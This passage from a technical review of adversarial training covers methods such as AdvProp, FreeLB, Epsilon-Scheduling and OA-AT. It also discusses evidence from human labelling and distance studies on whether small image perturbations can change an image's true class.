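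The advantage is smaller when fine-tuning on the new task updates the whole network. The best robust networks then beat the best ordinary ones by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on Caltech-256, but not on cars, flowers or pets. For high-resolution images, an L2 radius between 0.05 and 0.25 is reasonable to try. For low-resolution images, radii of 1 to 3 gave better results.

### Higher clean accuracy with AdvProp

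Neither set of results so far shows a clear rise in clean accuracy on the original task, but Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) obtained one on ImageNet in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. Their method, AdvProp, trains on clean and attacked images together but normalises them separately.

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using their mean and variance over the current batch. Attacked images produce different feature statistics from clean ones, so the statistics of a mixed batch fit neither group well. AdvProp therefore gives each of these layers an auxiliary copy and trains as follows:

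1. Attack a clean batch, with the network using its auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. Pass the clean batch through the main normalisation layers and the attacked batch through the auxiliary ones. All other weights are shared.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights to reduce the sum.

After training, the auxiliary layers are no longer needed and the network uses only the main ones.

Xie and colleagues tested L-infinity radii from 1/255 to 4/255 on EfficientNets, a family of networks that increase in size from B0 to B7. The table shows ImageNet accuracies (%), with the last column giving results for the same mixture of images without separate normalisation.

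| Network | Ordinary training | AdvProp, 1/255 | AdvProp, 4/255 | Not separated, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B0 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 77.1 | 76.2 |
| B3 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 81.8 | about 81.3 |
| B5 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 84.3 | about 83.8 |
| B7 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 85.1 |

The smallest network gains 0.3 points of accuracy at a radius of 1/255 but loses accuracy at 4/255. The largest gains 0.7 points at 4/255 and 0.8 at 6/255. When the radius is chosen separately for each network, those smaller than B4 gain at most 0.4 points, and those larger than B4 gain at least 0.6.

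Separation matters most for small EfficientNets and for ResNets. At 4/255, mixed training without separation lowered the accuracy of four ResNets by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised their accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points. EfficientNet-B7 gained 0.6 points even without separation, so a large enough network of the right design can apparently handle clean and adversarial images with one set of statistics. ResNet-200 still lost 1.4 points, so size alone isn't enough.

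Xie and colleagues also tested trained AdvProp networks on clean images using the auxiliary normalisation layers instead of the main ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points for B0 and 1.9 for B7, although every other weight was the same. Some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training may therefore come from normalisation statistics that don't fit clean images.

AdvProp doesn't always improve clean accuracy. When Kireev and colleagues used it to train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training. But they chose the radius for accuracy on damaged images, so a different radius might have done better on clean ones.

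AdvProp also requires more computation during training. With a five-step attack, each batch needs five passes to build the attack and two more to train on the clean and attacked images, compared with one in ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that cutting training to 15 epochs to compensate left accuracy at 66.8%, far below that of full AdvProp. The extra training can still save computation when the network is used, because B6 with AdvProp reaches 84.8%, more than the ordinarily trained B7, with about half the computation per image.

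### Small perturbations in language models

The FreeLB method (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) also produced gains on text. Replacing a word can change a sentence's meaning, so FreeLB instead perturbs word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. It limits the L2 size of the whole perturbation, which is meant to preserve the sentence's meaning.

FreeLB takes K attack steps for each batch and updates the weights using the average of the weight gradients from all K perturbed inputs, whereas ordinary PGD training uses only the final perturbed input. The attack already computes most of what is needed for these gradients, so they require almost no extra computation.

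Fine-tuning with FreeLB raised the overall score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4 for the language model BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the stronger RoBERTa-large.

The trade-off returns when the perturbations grow. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, trained BERT-base on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, with step sizes from 0.01 to 0.07. With both PGD and FreeLB, larger steps lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy. At the largest step sizes, training failed to converge.

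They explain this with a first-order approximation. If each attack step is δ_t = αg_t, where α is the step size and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, the loss after k steps is roughly

$$L(x+\delta_1+\dots+\delta_k)\;\approx\;L(x)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\|\delta_t\|_2^2\;=\;L(x)+\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{k}\|g_t\|_2^2$$

The training loss is thus approximately the clean loss plus a penalty on steep gradients, and the penalty's weight grows with α. FreeLB averages over the steps, which gives early steps more weight than late ones. With three steps, its penalty weights add up to 2, while PGD's add up to 3. This fits the experiment, in which PGD improved robustness more than FreeLB but also reduced clean accuracy more. The approximation ignores the projection and the rescaling of the gradient, and becomes less accurate as the steps get larger.

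Zhu, Liu and colleagues say that their result contradicts earlier reports of gains in both accuracy and robustness. But their plots cover only SST-2, where FreeLB raised BERT-base's accuracy by just 0.1 points in the original experiments. Accuracy could rise slightly on some tasks and still fall at larger step sizes.

### Augmentation, smoothing or scarce data

The gains have three plausible explanations. Attacked inputs are extra training examples, so they may work as data augmentation. Training on them also smooths the loss around each input. When data is scarce, learning to ignore weak patterns can remove more noise than signal, as in the Gaussian example with 25 training examples.

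Kireev and colleagues tested smoothing the loss by directly penalising the size of its gradient, which is equivalent to adversarial training when the radius is small enough. With the penalty tuned for damaged images, accuracy on them rose to about 78%, while L2 adversarial training reached 83.4% with almost the same clean accuracy. A flatter loss at the original image therefore accounts for less than half of the improvement from adversarial training.

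Training with random noise is a way to test the augmentation account. Adding Gaussian noise to every training image raised accuracy on damaged images to 80.5%, but the network became specialised to that amount of noise, with higher loss on cleaner images. Adding noise to only half of the images mostly fixed this and gave 85.0%, more than adversarial training. That comparison favours the noise method, though, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 kinds of damage in the test. Neither version of noise training improved clean accuracy.

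AdvProp gives more direct evidence about clean accuracy. ResNets gain accuracy when the extra images are normalised separately and lose it when they aren't, though the kind of image is the same. Extra examples alone therefore can't explain the gain. Xie and colleagues argue that AdvProp prevents overfitting, which would fit the larger gains in larger networks. They also suggest that small networks may lack the capacity to learn from strong attacks.

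Evidence for the scarce-data account is mixed. With FreeLB, RoBERTa-large gained about 3.6 points on CoLA, a grammar task with 8,500 training examples, and only 0.4 on MNLI, which has 393,000. But BERT-base got worse on MRPC, a paraphrase task with 3,700 examples. These tasks differ in much more than size, whereas the earlier MNIST experiments by Tsipras and colleagues varied the amount of data within one task and found that the benefit shrank as the training set grew.

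### Fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model

A small radius can substantially reduce clean accuracy when training starts from an ordinary pretrained network. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, fine-tuned two such networks, a ViT and a Swin transformer, on five image datasets. With adversarial fine-tuning at 1/255, clean accuracy was up to 14% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. At 4/255, it was at least 10% lower in every case.

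Adversarial fine-tuning also delayed learning. Ordinary fine-tuning improved validation accuracy from the first epoch, but with adversarial fine-tuning at 4/255, accuracy on clean validation images didn't rise above 5% until about epoch 10 of 50 on Caltech-256, about epoch 25 on a car dataset, and past epoch 30 on an aircraft dataset. The length of the delay had a correlation above 90% with the loss of final accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues think that the attack distorts the useful pretrained features before the network has adapted to the new task.

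Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, starts with ordinary fine-tuning and introduces the attack gradually. If the target radius is ε_g, the radius at epoch t is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \varepsilon_g\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

With T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, the network first learns the task, then trains on increasingly strong attacks for 25 epochs, and then trains at the full radius for the rest of the 50 epochs. Switching suddenly from zero to the full radius made training unstable, and validation accuracy collapsed and didn't recover unless the switch came early.

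To compare models, Ngnawé and colleagues also introduced *expected robustness*, which averages accuracy over all test radii from zero to the target:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

Acc(ε) is accuracy under attack at radius ε, so Acc(0) is clean accuracy. The table shows results for a fixed radius, then for the schedule, on four of their 60 combinations of network, dataset and radius. All values are percentages, and the attacks use AutoPGD. CLIP-ConvNeXt is a ConvNeXt pretrained on images with captions.

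| Network, dataset and target radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at target radius | Expected robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin, aircraft, 4/255 | 7.70 → 73.80 | 4.80 → 32.00 | 6.11 → 53.75 |
| Swin, dogs, 4/255 | 61.89 → 72.70 | 26.89 → 24.32 | 44.17 → 48.50 |
| ConvNeXt, Caltech-256, 4/255 | 83.27 → 89.41 | 61.54 → 61.45 | 73.08 → 77.23 |
| CLIP-ConvNeXt, cars, 8/255 | 1.30 → 90.00 | 1.10 → 55.20 | 1.25 → 77.14 |

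The schedule gave higher clean accuracy and expected robustness than a fixed radius in all 60 combinations. The fixed radius gave higher accuracy at the target radius in nine of the 30 combinations at 4/255 and two of the 30 at 8/255.

The schedule also reduces the total amount of adversarial training, which could itself raise clean accuracy. But that reduction would normally lower robustness, and robustness improved in most combinations. Much of the drop in clean accuracy at a fixed radius therefore seems to come from poor optimisation rather than from the radius itself. This is supported by a comparison on aircraft at 4/255 without the schedule, where a Swin with robust pretraining reached 74.00% clean accuracy and one with ordinary pretraining reached 7.70%.

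These comparisons use 4/255 and 8/255, so they don't show how much of the loss at 1/255 the schedule would recover.

Expected robustness is useful when attack strength varies, but it depends on how likely each strength is. The uniform average gives small and large attacks equal weight. In the dog example, this makes the scheduled model look better even though it is 2.6 points worse at the full radius. An attacker who can always use the full radius has no reason to use less, so a defender facing one should compare accuracy at that radius.

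### Robust accuracy at the customary test radii

A model trained at a tiny radius has some robustness beyond that radius. Kireev and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 model, trained at an L2 radius of 0.1, against attacks of up to 0.5 and found it substantially more robust than an ordinary model.

MadryLab's CIFAR-10 results show how quickly that protection can fade. The ResNet-50 trained at L2 0.25 has about 21% accuracy at four times its training radius and less than 1% at eight times. If accuracy fell at a similar rate for a model trained at L-infinity 1/255, it would be perhaps 20% at 4/255 and almost zero at 8/255. This is a rough extrapolation from one norm to another, because the studies above don't report accuracy at either radius for such a model.

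ImageNet models may do worse, since MadryLab's 4/255 model is already down to about 13% at just twice its training radius.

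## Whether the allowed perturbations change the true class

Adversarial training gives every altered image the label of the original. If a change within the radius turns a picture of a horse into a picture of a dog, the model learns to call the dog a horse. A radius can therefore be too large regardless of the training method or the network.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that allowed perturbations can change the true class of handwritten digits. For photographs, the evidence conflicts. Images of different classes are so far apart that budgets of 8/255 and even 16/255 look safe, but people couldn't recognise the original class in some images altered by 8/255.

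### The smallest label-changing perturbation

The argument uses a labelling oracle O, which returns the true class of any possible image, or the symbol ⊥ if the image shows nothing recognisable. In practice, the oracle is the judgement of a group of people. For an image x of class y, the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation is

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

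A change that only makes the image unrecognisable doesn't count.

Suppose a classifier predicts y for x and for every image within ε of it. If ε is larger than ε\*(x), at least one of those images belongs to another class, and the classifier gets it wrong. Better training can't prevent this error, because a classifier that got the image right would not be robust at radius ε.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of adversarial example:

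- In a *sensitivity-based* example, a change within the radius alters the model's prediction. This is the usual kind, and the usual definition assumes that the true class stays the same.
- In an *invariance-based* example, a change within the radius alters the true class, but the model's prediction stays the same.

Setting ε just below ε\*(x) rules out invariance-based examples within the radius around x. It would also deal with the sensitivity-based ones if every harmless change were smaller than every label-changing one. This requires the distance measure to be *aligned* with the oracle, which means that every image of x's class is closer to x than any image of another class:

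$$\mathrm{dist}(x,x_1)<\mathrm{dist}(x,x_2)\quad\text{whenever } O(x_1)=O(x)\ne O(x_2)$$

Pixel norms do not match human judgement of how much an image has changed. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, show small photographs that look almost the same after a slight shift and rotation, although at least one pixel value has changed by 87% of its range. Tramèr and colleagues replace a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a change of L2 size 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A model that resists only smaller changes may be fooled by harmless ones of size 19, but resisting all changes of that size would require it to keep calling the pineapple a goldfinch.

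A better distance measure might seem to be the answer, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. The proof works in both directions:

1. Given an aligned distance, store one correctly labelled example of each class, and give any new image the label of the nearest stored example. The stored example of the right class is always the nearest, so this classifier makes no mistakes.
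2. Given a perfect classifier, set the distance between two images to 0 if it puts them in the same class and to 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned.

A distance measure closer to human perception can still reduce the misalignment, but nobody can eliminate it without first solving the classification task that the distance was supposed to help with.

### People's labels for altered digits

To find out whether label-changing perturbations exist within common radii, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits and asked people to label them. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks resisted large perturbations. For each L-infinity example, they:

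1. chose a class that the digit could plausibly turn into, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1;
2. searched the training digits of that class for the closest match, allowing rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels, shears of up to 20% and resizing by up to 50%;
3. moved each pixel of the original towards the match by no more than the radius.

This process uses no model, so the same images can test any network. The researchers made 100 images automatically at each radius, and one researcher also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

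Forty evaluators each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Every evaluator gave the same label on 98 of 100 unaltered digits. The study counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of evaluators agreed on a class other than the original. The table shows how often alterations succeeded.

| L-infinity radius | Automatic alterations (%) | Handmade alterations (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
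| 0.3 | 21 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 88 |

The automatic search can miss label-changing perturbations, so its rates are lower bounds. The handmade images show that ε\*(x) is at most 0.4 for most digits. The jump between 0.3 and 0.4 probably occurs because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. At 0.4, an editor can dim the original strokes to a brightness of 0.6 and draw new ones at 0.4, which leaves little contrast between them.

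Tramèr and colleagues then tested networks on the automatically altered digits that people assigned to a new class. The table shows results for three of these networks. Binary-ABS is a defence that rounds each pixel to black or white. Robust accuracy uses the original labels, as usual. All values are percentages.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people, changed digits at 0.3 | Agreement with people, changed digits at 0.4 |
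| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 99 | 0 | 33 | 51 |
| PGD training at 0.3 | 99 | 92 | 0 | 16 |
| Binary-ABS | 99 | 77 | 0 | 8 |

At a perturbation budget of 0.3, the two networks with high robust accuracy agreed with people on none of the changed digits, while the network with no robustness agreed on a third. These results come from small samples, around 20 digits at 0.3 and 40 at 0.4, but the other robust networks in the study also agreed with people less often than the non-robust one. Agreement is higher at 0.4 because a larger alteration is more likely to change a network's prediction.

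Even a correct proof that a model's prediction won't change guarantees a wrong answer when the perturbation changes the true class. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) presents an MNIST model with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 can alter its correct prediction. Tramèr and colleagues ran this model on all 100 automatically altered digits at 0.4, including those that people still labelled as before. The model gave the original label to 96% of them, but its labels matched people's on 63% (their introduction gives 60%). On the handmade digits, its labels matched people's on 12%.

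Networks trained with PGD at larger radii, up to 0.4, matched human labels less often on the changed digits. The decline began well below the radius at which the evaluators' labels changed. Even training at around 0.1 made a network less accurate on these digits than ordinary training did. Robustness, however, hardly extends past the training radius. A network trained at 0.2 has only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it is already more likely than an ordinary network to misclassify a digit whose true class has changed at 0.3. Keeping ε below ε\*(x) therefore avoids the errors that robustness makes inevitable, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will classify inputs correctly when larger perturbations change their class.

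### Why clean accuracy can stay high

The PGD-trained network in the table missed every change of class at a perturbation budget of 0.3 and still classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly. A network can therefore miss real changes of class without raising its clean error, because the MNIST test set contains few digits like the altered ones.

If the shape of a digit determines its class and an attacker can change the shape, a network that withstands the attack must be using something else. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this robustness to *overly robust features*, which predict the label in a particular dataset and survive large perturbations, but don't determine the class for people. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. People can write an 8 with a thick or a thin pen, so this number shouldn't help much in recognizing an 8, but it is a fairly good predictor in MNIST.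 It also barely changes under an attack of 0.4, which can't push a pixel near 0 or 1 across 0.5.

A simple classification problem, adapted from the one by Tsipras and colleagues, shows how such features work. The true class z is +1 or −1, and the inputs are:

- x₁ = z/2, which alone determines the true class, so a change of more than 0.5 can alter it;
- x₂, which equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise;
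- d weak features, each with mean z/√d and variance k.

In the world at large, k is high. At k = 100, x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time. But people who build datasets leave out unusual cases, which strengthens accidental correlations. In the model, this lowers k to just above 1. At k = 1.02, x₂ matches the class 99% of the time.

When a classifier is trained on the curated data at an L-infinity radius of 0.6, the attacker can reverse the sign of x₁ but not of x₂, which is always 1 or −1. This makes x₁ useless under attack. At any radius below 1, a classifier that uses only x₂ matches the original label on about 99% of inputs, attacked or not. (This ignores a small share of wrong labels that Tramèr and colleagues include.) But reversing the sign of x₁ always changes the true class, while the classifier's prediction stays the same.

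The same problem appears when a label-changing radius does reduce clean accuracy. With uncurated data at k = 100, the best robust classifier at radius 0.6 must still rely on x₂, which is right only 50.5% of the time, although x₁ would classify every unaltered input correctly. The radius and the true classes are the same in both cases, but the loss in clean accuracy rises from 1 point to nearly 50. The loss depends on whether the dataset contains an overly robust feature that can replace the real one. MNIST apparently contains one. Photographs may contain fewer, in which case label changes would reduce clean accuracy more, but the MNIST experiments can't test that.

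Training on more varied images should weaken the substitutes. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting the digits before each attack. As expected, high robust accuracy was harder to reach at large radii, and the networks' labels for the changed digits matched people's labels more often. But networks trained at large radii still matched people's labels less often than an undefended network did.

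### How far apart photographs are

Nobody can compute ε\*(x) for a photograph, because it depends on human judgement of every possible image nearby. Distances between existing images are much easier to measure. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, computed the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class.

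An attacker with radius ε can reach every image in a ball of radius ε around the original. If two images of different classes are less than 2ε apart, their balls overlap, and the attacker can turn both into the same image, so no classifier can get both right. The table gives the smallest distances between images of different classes and the radius at which the balls of two such training images first meet. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

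| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Radius where training balls first meet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 27/255 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 12/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 23/255 |

The smallest distance for CIFAR-10, 0.212, is 54 grey levels, so the balls first meet at a radius of 27/255. The balls around a test image and a training image from another class first meet at 28/255. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

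Yang and colleagues also prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every image in the data correctly, even after any change of size up to r. It gives each image the class of the nearest data point. A change of up to r leaves an image within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so its own class remains at least as close as any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy comes from current training methods, which perform much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, narrowed this gap for TRADES and improved both clean and robust accuracy.

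The first overlap involves only the closest pair of images, which may be unusual. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a set of images under attack. For two classes with the same number of images, the method is:

1. Find every pair of images, one from each class, that are no more than 2ε apart.
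2. Choose as many of these pairs as possible without using any image twice.
3. Count one unavoidable error for each chosen pair.

If each class has 2,000 images and step 2 yields 100 pairs, every classifier makes at least 100 errors on the 4,000 images, an error rate of 2.5%. This bound comes from optimal transport, which studies the lowest-cost way to move one distribution onto another. Here, moving an image onto one from the other class costs 0 if the two are within 2ε of each other and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest average cost, the minimum error is (1 − C)/2, and Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves it.

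For 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from each of two classes, the minimum error stays at zero up to an L-infinity radius of about 0.2, or 51/255. This radius is higher than 27/255 because the calculation covers only two classes and a fraction of the images, and a larger collection is more likely to contain a close pair. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the minimum error for two equally sized classes is 50%.

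*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding et al., 2023) extends the calculation to more than two classes. This is harder because three images from different classes can conflict in two ways. If an attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three, a classifier that guesses between the two candidates is right half the time. If all three can be made identical, the best possible accuracy is a third. On CIFAR-10, though, conflicts among three or more images hardly affect the minimum error at small radii.

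For the full CIFAR-10 training set, the minimum error is zero at L2 radii of 1.0 and 2.0, two and four times the usual radius. The best models with proven robustness had errors of 60% and 80% at those radii. These figures overstate the models' true error because they include images for which a proof failed. But Dai and colleagues also trained a TRADES network on only three classes (planes, birds and ships), and its error under attack was still around 60% at a radius where the minimum is close to zero.

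At perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, no pair of CIFAR-10 training images forces a classifier to make an error. At least one pair does at 32/255, a budget that some published defences aim for, according to Tramèr and colleagues.

### Why separated images don't rule out label changes

These calculations cover only collected images, but the true class changes among the possible images between them. Suppose a photograph of a horse and a photograph of a dog are 60 grey levels apart, and some change of 10 grey levels makes the horse look like a dog. Balls of radius 20 around the two photographs don't overlap, so a classifier can be perfectly robust at that radius by the standard definition. Such a classifier must label every image in the ball around the horse photograph a horse, including the altered image that people see as a dog.

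Class separation therefore gives only an upper limit on ε\*(x). Replacing x with the nearest image of another class changes the label, so ε\*(x) can't exceed the distance to that image, but a much smaller change may be enough. Distances between images can show that a radius is too large, but not that it is small enough.

Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, so the balls around them don't meet until their radius reaches about 0.37. Yet Tramèr and colleagues changed the class that people saw in more than a fifth of digits with a budget of only 0.3. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only the available images and don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution.

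No CIFAR-10 test image lies within 56/255 of a training image from another class, so even training at a radius of 16/255 doesn't directly teach the model the wrong label for any test image. Any loss of clean accuracy from label changes must therefore be indirect. For example, a model that learns to call dog-like images horses may come to ignore the shape of a dog's head, and then do worse on ordinary dogs.

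### What people see in perturbed photographs

Human studies measure label changes directly. Sharif and colleagues showed 399 people 25 small images each from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Some people saw unaltered images, some saw images altered to fool only a network, and others saw images altered within the same limit to mislead people too. Because the groups were separate, nobody could compare an altered image with its original. When the researchers changed about 4% of the pixels in a digit without limiting the size of each change, people gave the original label only 3% of the time.

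Tramèr and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that L-infinity changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. That is just below 27/255, so people's labels can change before any two training balls meet. Tramèr and colleagues also give an ImageNet example where a pattern within a budget of 16/255 makes a cat look like a shower curtain print. Both are ImageNet classes, but one example doesn't show how common such changes are.

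Whether a perturbation of a given size changes the class people see depends heavily on the model used to create it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, attacked ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks and showed the resulting images to 119 participants. They saw each 224-by-224 image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine animal classes. At an L2 size of 30, attacks on the ordinary network had little effect on people's choices, while attacks on a network trained at an L2 radius of 3 made about 90% of responses differ from the original class. When the attack aimed for a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

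An L2 size of 30 is ten times the usual training radius on ImageNet. It changes each pixel value by about 20/255 (root mean square), but is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, about 130. With the same robust network, the chance of people choosing the target class already passed 10% at an L2 size of about 9. Disrupting people's responses worked about equally well at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the brief viewing time probably doesn't explain the errors.

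The difference between the two networks suggests that label changes become more of a problem as a network becomes more robust during training. An ordinary network is easy to fool with patterns that mean nothing to people, but a robust network ignores most of those, so an attack has to change features that people also use. If the same holds during training, later attack images will look more like other classes than early ones do at the same radius.

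The strongest evidence that perturbations within a commonly used radius can change the true class comes from Bartoldson and colleagues. They trained a CIFAR-10 model to 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, then examined the 2,629 test images on which it failed. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled each altered image. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid.

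Only some of these invalid images are label changes in the sense of ε\*(x). In 39% of them, about 280 images or just under 3% of the test set, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Most of the rest were too ambiguous to classify, so the oracle would return ⊥ for them.

In those 280 or so cases, the model's prediction changed along with people's. On MNIST, by contrast, robust networks missed the change. The CIFAR-10 model was right by human judgement, but the benchmark kept the original labels and counted these predictions as errors. Removing all the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

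Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full set of attacked images, assuming they would correctly classify every image that the model did. Separately, they predicted that robust accuracy would grow with computing power and training data but level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. The two figures are close, but this could be partly a coincidence, because the prediction extrapolates far beyond any model they trained.

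The figure of 727 could be too high or too low. The raters were few and belonged to the research team. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so some of the 727 were probably already hard to recognise. But AutoAttack searched for changes that fool a network, not people, and an attack designed to change human labels might succeed on many images that the study counted as valid or didn't examine.

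The raters judged images from a test attack, which is stronger than the attack used in training. Bartoldson and colleagues give one example of a training image that became invalid, a horse that looks partly like a dog after ten steps of PGD at 8/255. They didn't measure how often this happens, so the share of wrongly labelled training images at 8/255 is unknown.

Label changes can't be the main reason that small radii reduce clean accuracy, because CIFAR-10 networks already lose accuracy at 1/255, where none of these studies reports a label change. Label changes are a more plausible cause between 8/255 and 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues, who designed a training method to address this problem, found that PGD training lost 16 points of clean accuracy over that range. But the CIFAR-10 studies tested people at 8/255 and 25/255, not at 16/255, and none of them retrained a network without the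 label-changing images to measure how much clean accuracy recovered.

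## Training at large radii without demanding a constant prediction

At an L-infinity radius of 16/255, some attacks on a CIFAR-10 picture of a frog leave it looking like a frog, while others make it look partly like a deer. Ordinary adversarial training labels both results "frog". Addepalli and colleagues designed Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT) to relax this requirement when the class may have changed. A model trained with OA-AT at radii up to 16/255 has about the same clean accuracy as a good model trained at 8/255 and is more robust at both radii. However, most of the clean accuracy that OA-AT recovers comes from raising the radius gradually, and its designers didn't check with human raters whether it detects changes of class.

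### How OA-AT works

An ideal model would keep its prediction when people still see the original class and change it when they see a different one. People can't label every attacked image during training, so Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT) uses two attacks, one designed to preserve the class people see and one likely to change it.

The method builds on AWP, the version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights. At epoch t of T, the training radius is

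$$\varepsilon_t=\max\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{4},\;\varepsilon_{\max}\frac{t}{T}\Big)$$

When the maximum radius is 16/255 and training lasts 110 epochs, the radius stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then grows steadily. It passes 12/255 around epoch 83 and reaches 16/255 in the last epoch.

**Up to 12/255**, every batch gets ordinary adversarial training. The attack finds the δ that most increases the cross-entropy, and the network then minimises

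$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Addepalli and colleagues treat perturbations in this range as imperceptible, so they see no reason for the prediction to change.

**Above 12/255**, two kinds of batch alternate. In class-keeping batches, the loss stays the same but the attack maximises

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta)$$

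LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes the clean and perturbed images through a network and measures the distance between their internal features. Subtracting this distance from the attack's objective steers the attack towards changes that fool the classifier but leave the image looking similar.

In the other batches, the attack maximises cross-entropy alone within a reference radius at least as large as the maximum. Call the result δ̂, and let δ̃ be the same perturbation cut back to the current radius. The network then minimises

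$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x+\tilde\delta)\,\|\,\alpha f_\theta(x)+(1-\alpha)f_\theta(x+\hat\delta)\big)$$

The target now mixes the predictions on the clean image and on the more heavily attacked one. Over the last quarter of training, α falls from 1 to 0.8, λ rises from 0 to 1, and β rises from 1.5 to 3.

The relaxation is modest, even in the last epoch. If the network gives the clean image a 90% probability of being a frog, and the heavily attacked image a 20% probability of being a frog and 80% of being a deer, the target in that epoch is still 76% frog.

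OA-AT doesn't require training a second model, because it computes LPIPS with a running average of the network's own weights. Training a ResNet-18 with OA-AT took 7 hours 16 minutes on one GPU, compared with 7 hours 27 minutes with AWP.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table compares OA-AT with AWP, the strongest baseline in the study. The last column combines two attacks that use no gradients, Square Attack and RayS. All values are percentages of test images classified correctly.

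| Network and method | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 16/255 | Square and RayS at 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, AWP | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.23 | 27.20 |
| ResNet-18, OA-AT | 80.24 | 50.88 | 22.05 | 29.56 |
| WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 85.36 | 56.17 | 23.11 | 30.87 |
| WideResNet-34-10, OA-AT | 85.32 | 58.04 | 26.57 | 35.31 |

Clean accuracy is almost equal within each pair, but OA-AT's robust accuracy is one to two points higher at 8/255 and about three points higher at 16/255. The larger OA-AT network also used weight averaging and AutoAugment, an image augmentation method, but these don't explain its lead, because weight averaging barely changed the AWP results and AutoAugment made AWP less robust.

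The robustness of OA-AT also appears to be real. Its accuracy falls to zero as the test radius grows, and gradient-free attacks reduce it less than gradient-based attacks do. A model that only hid its gradients would often fail one of these checks.

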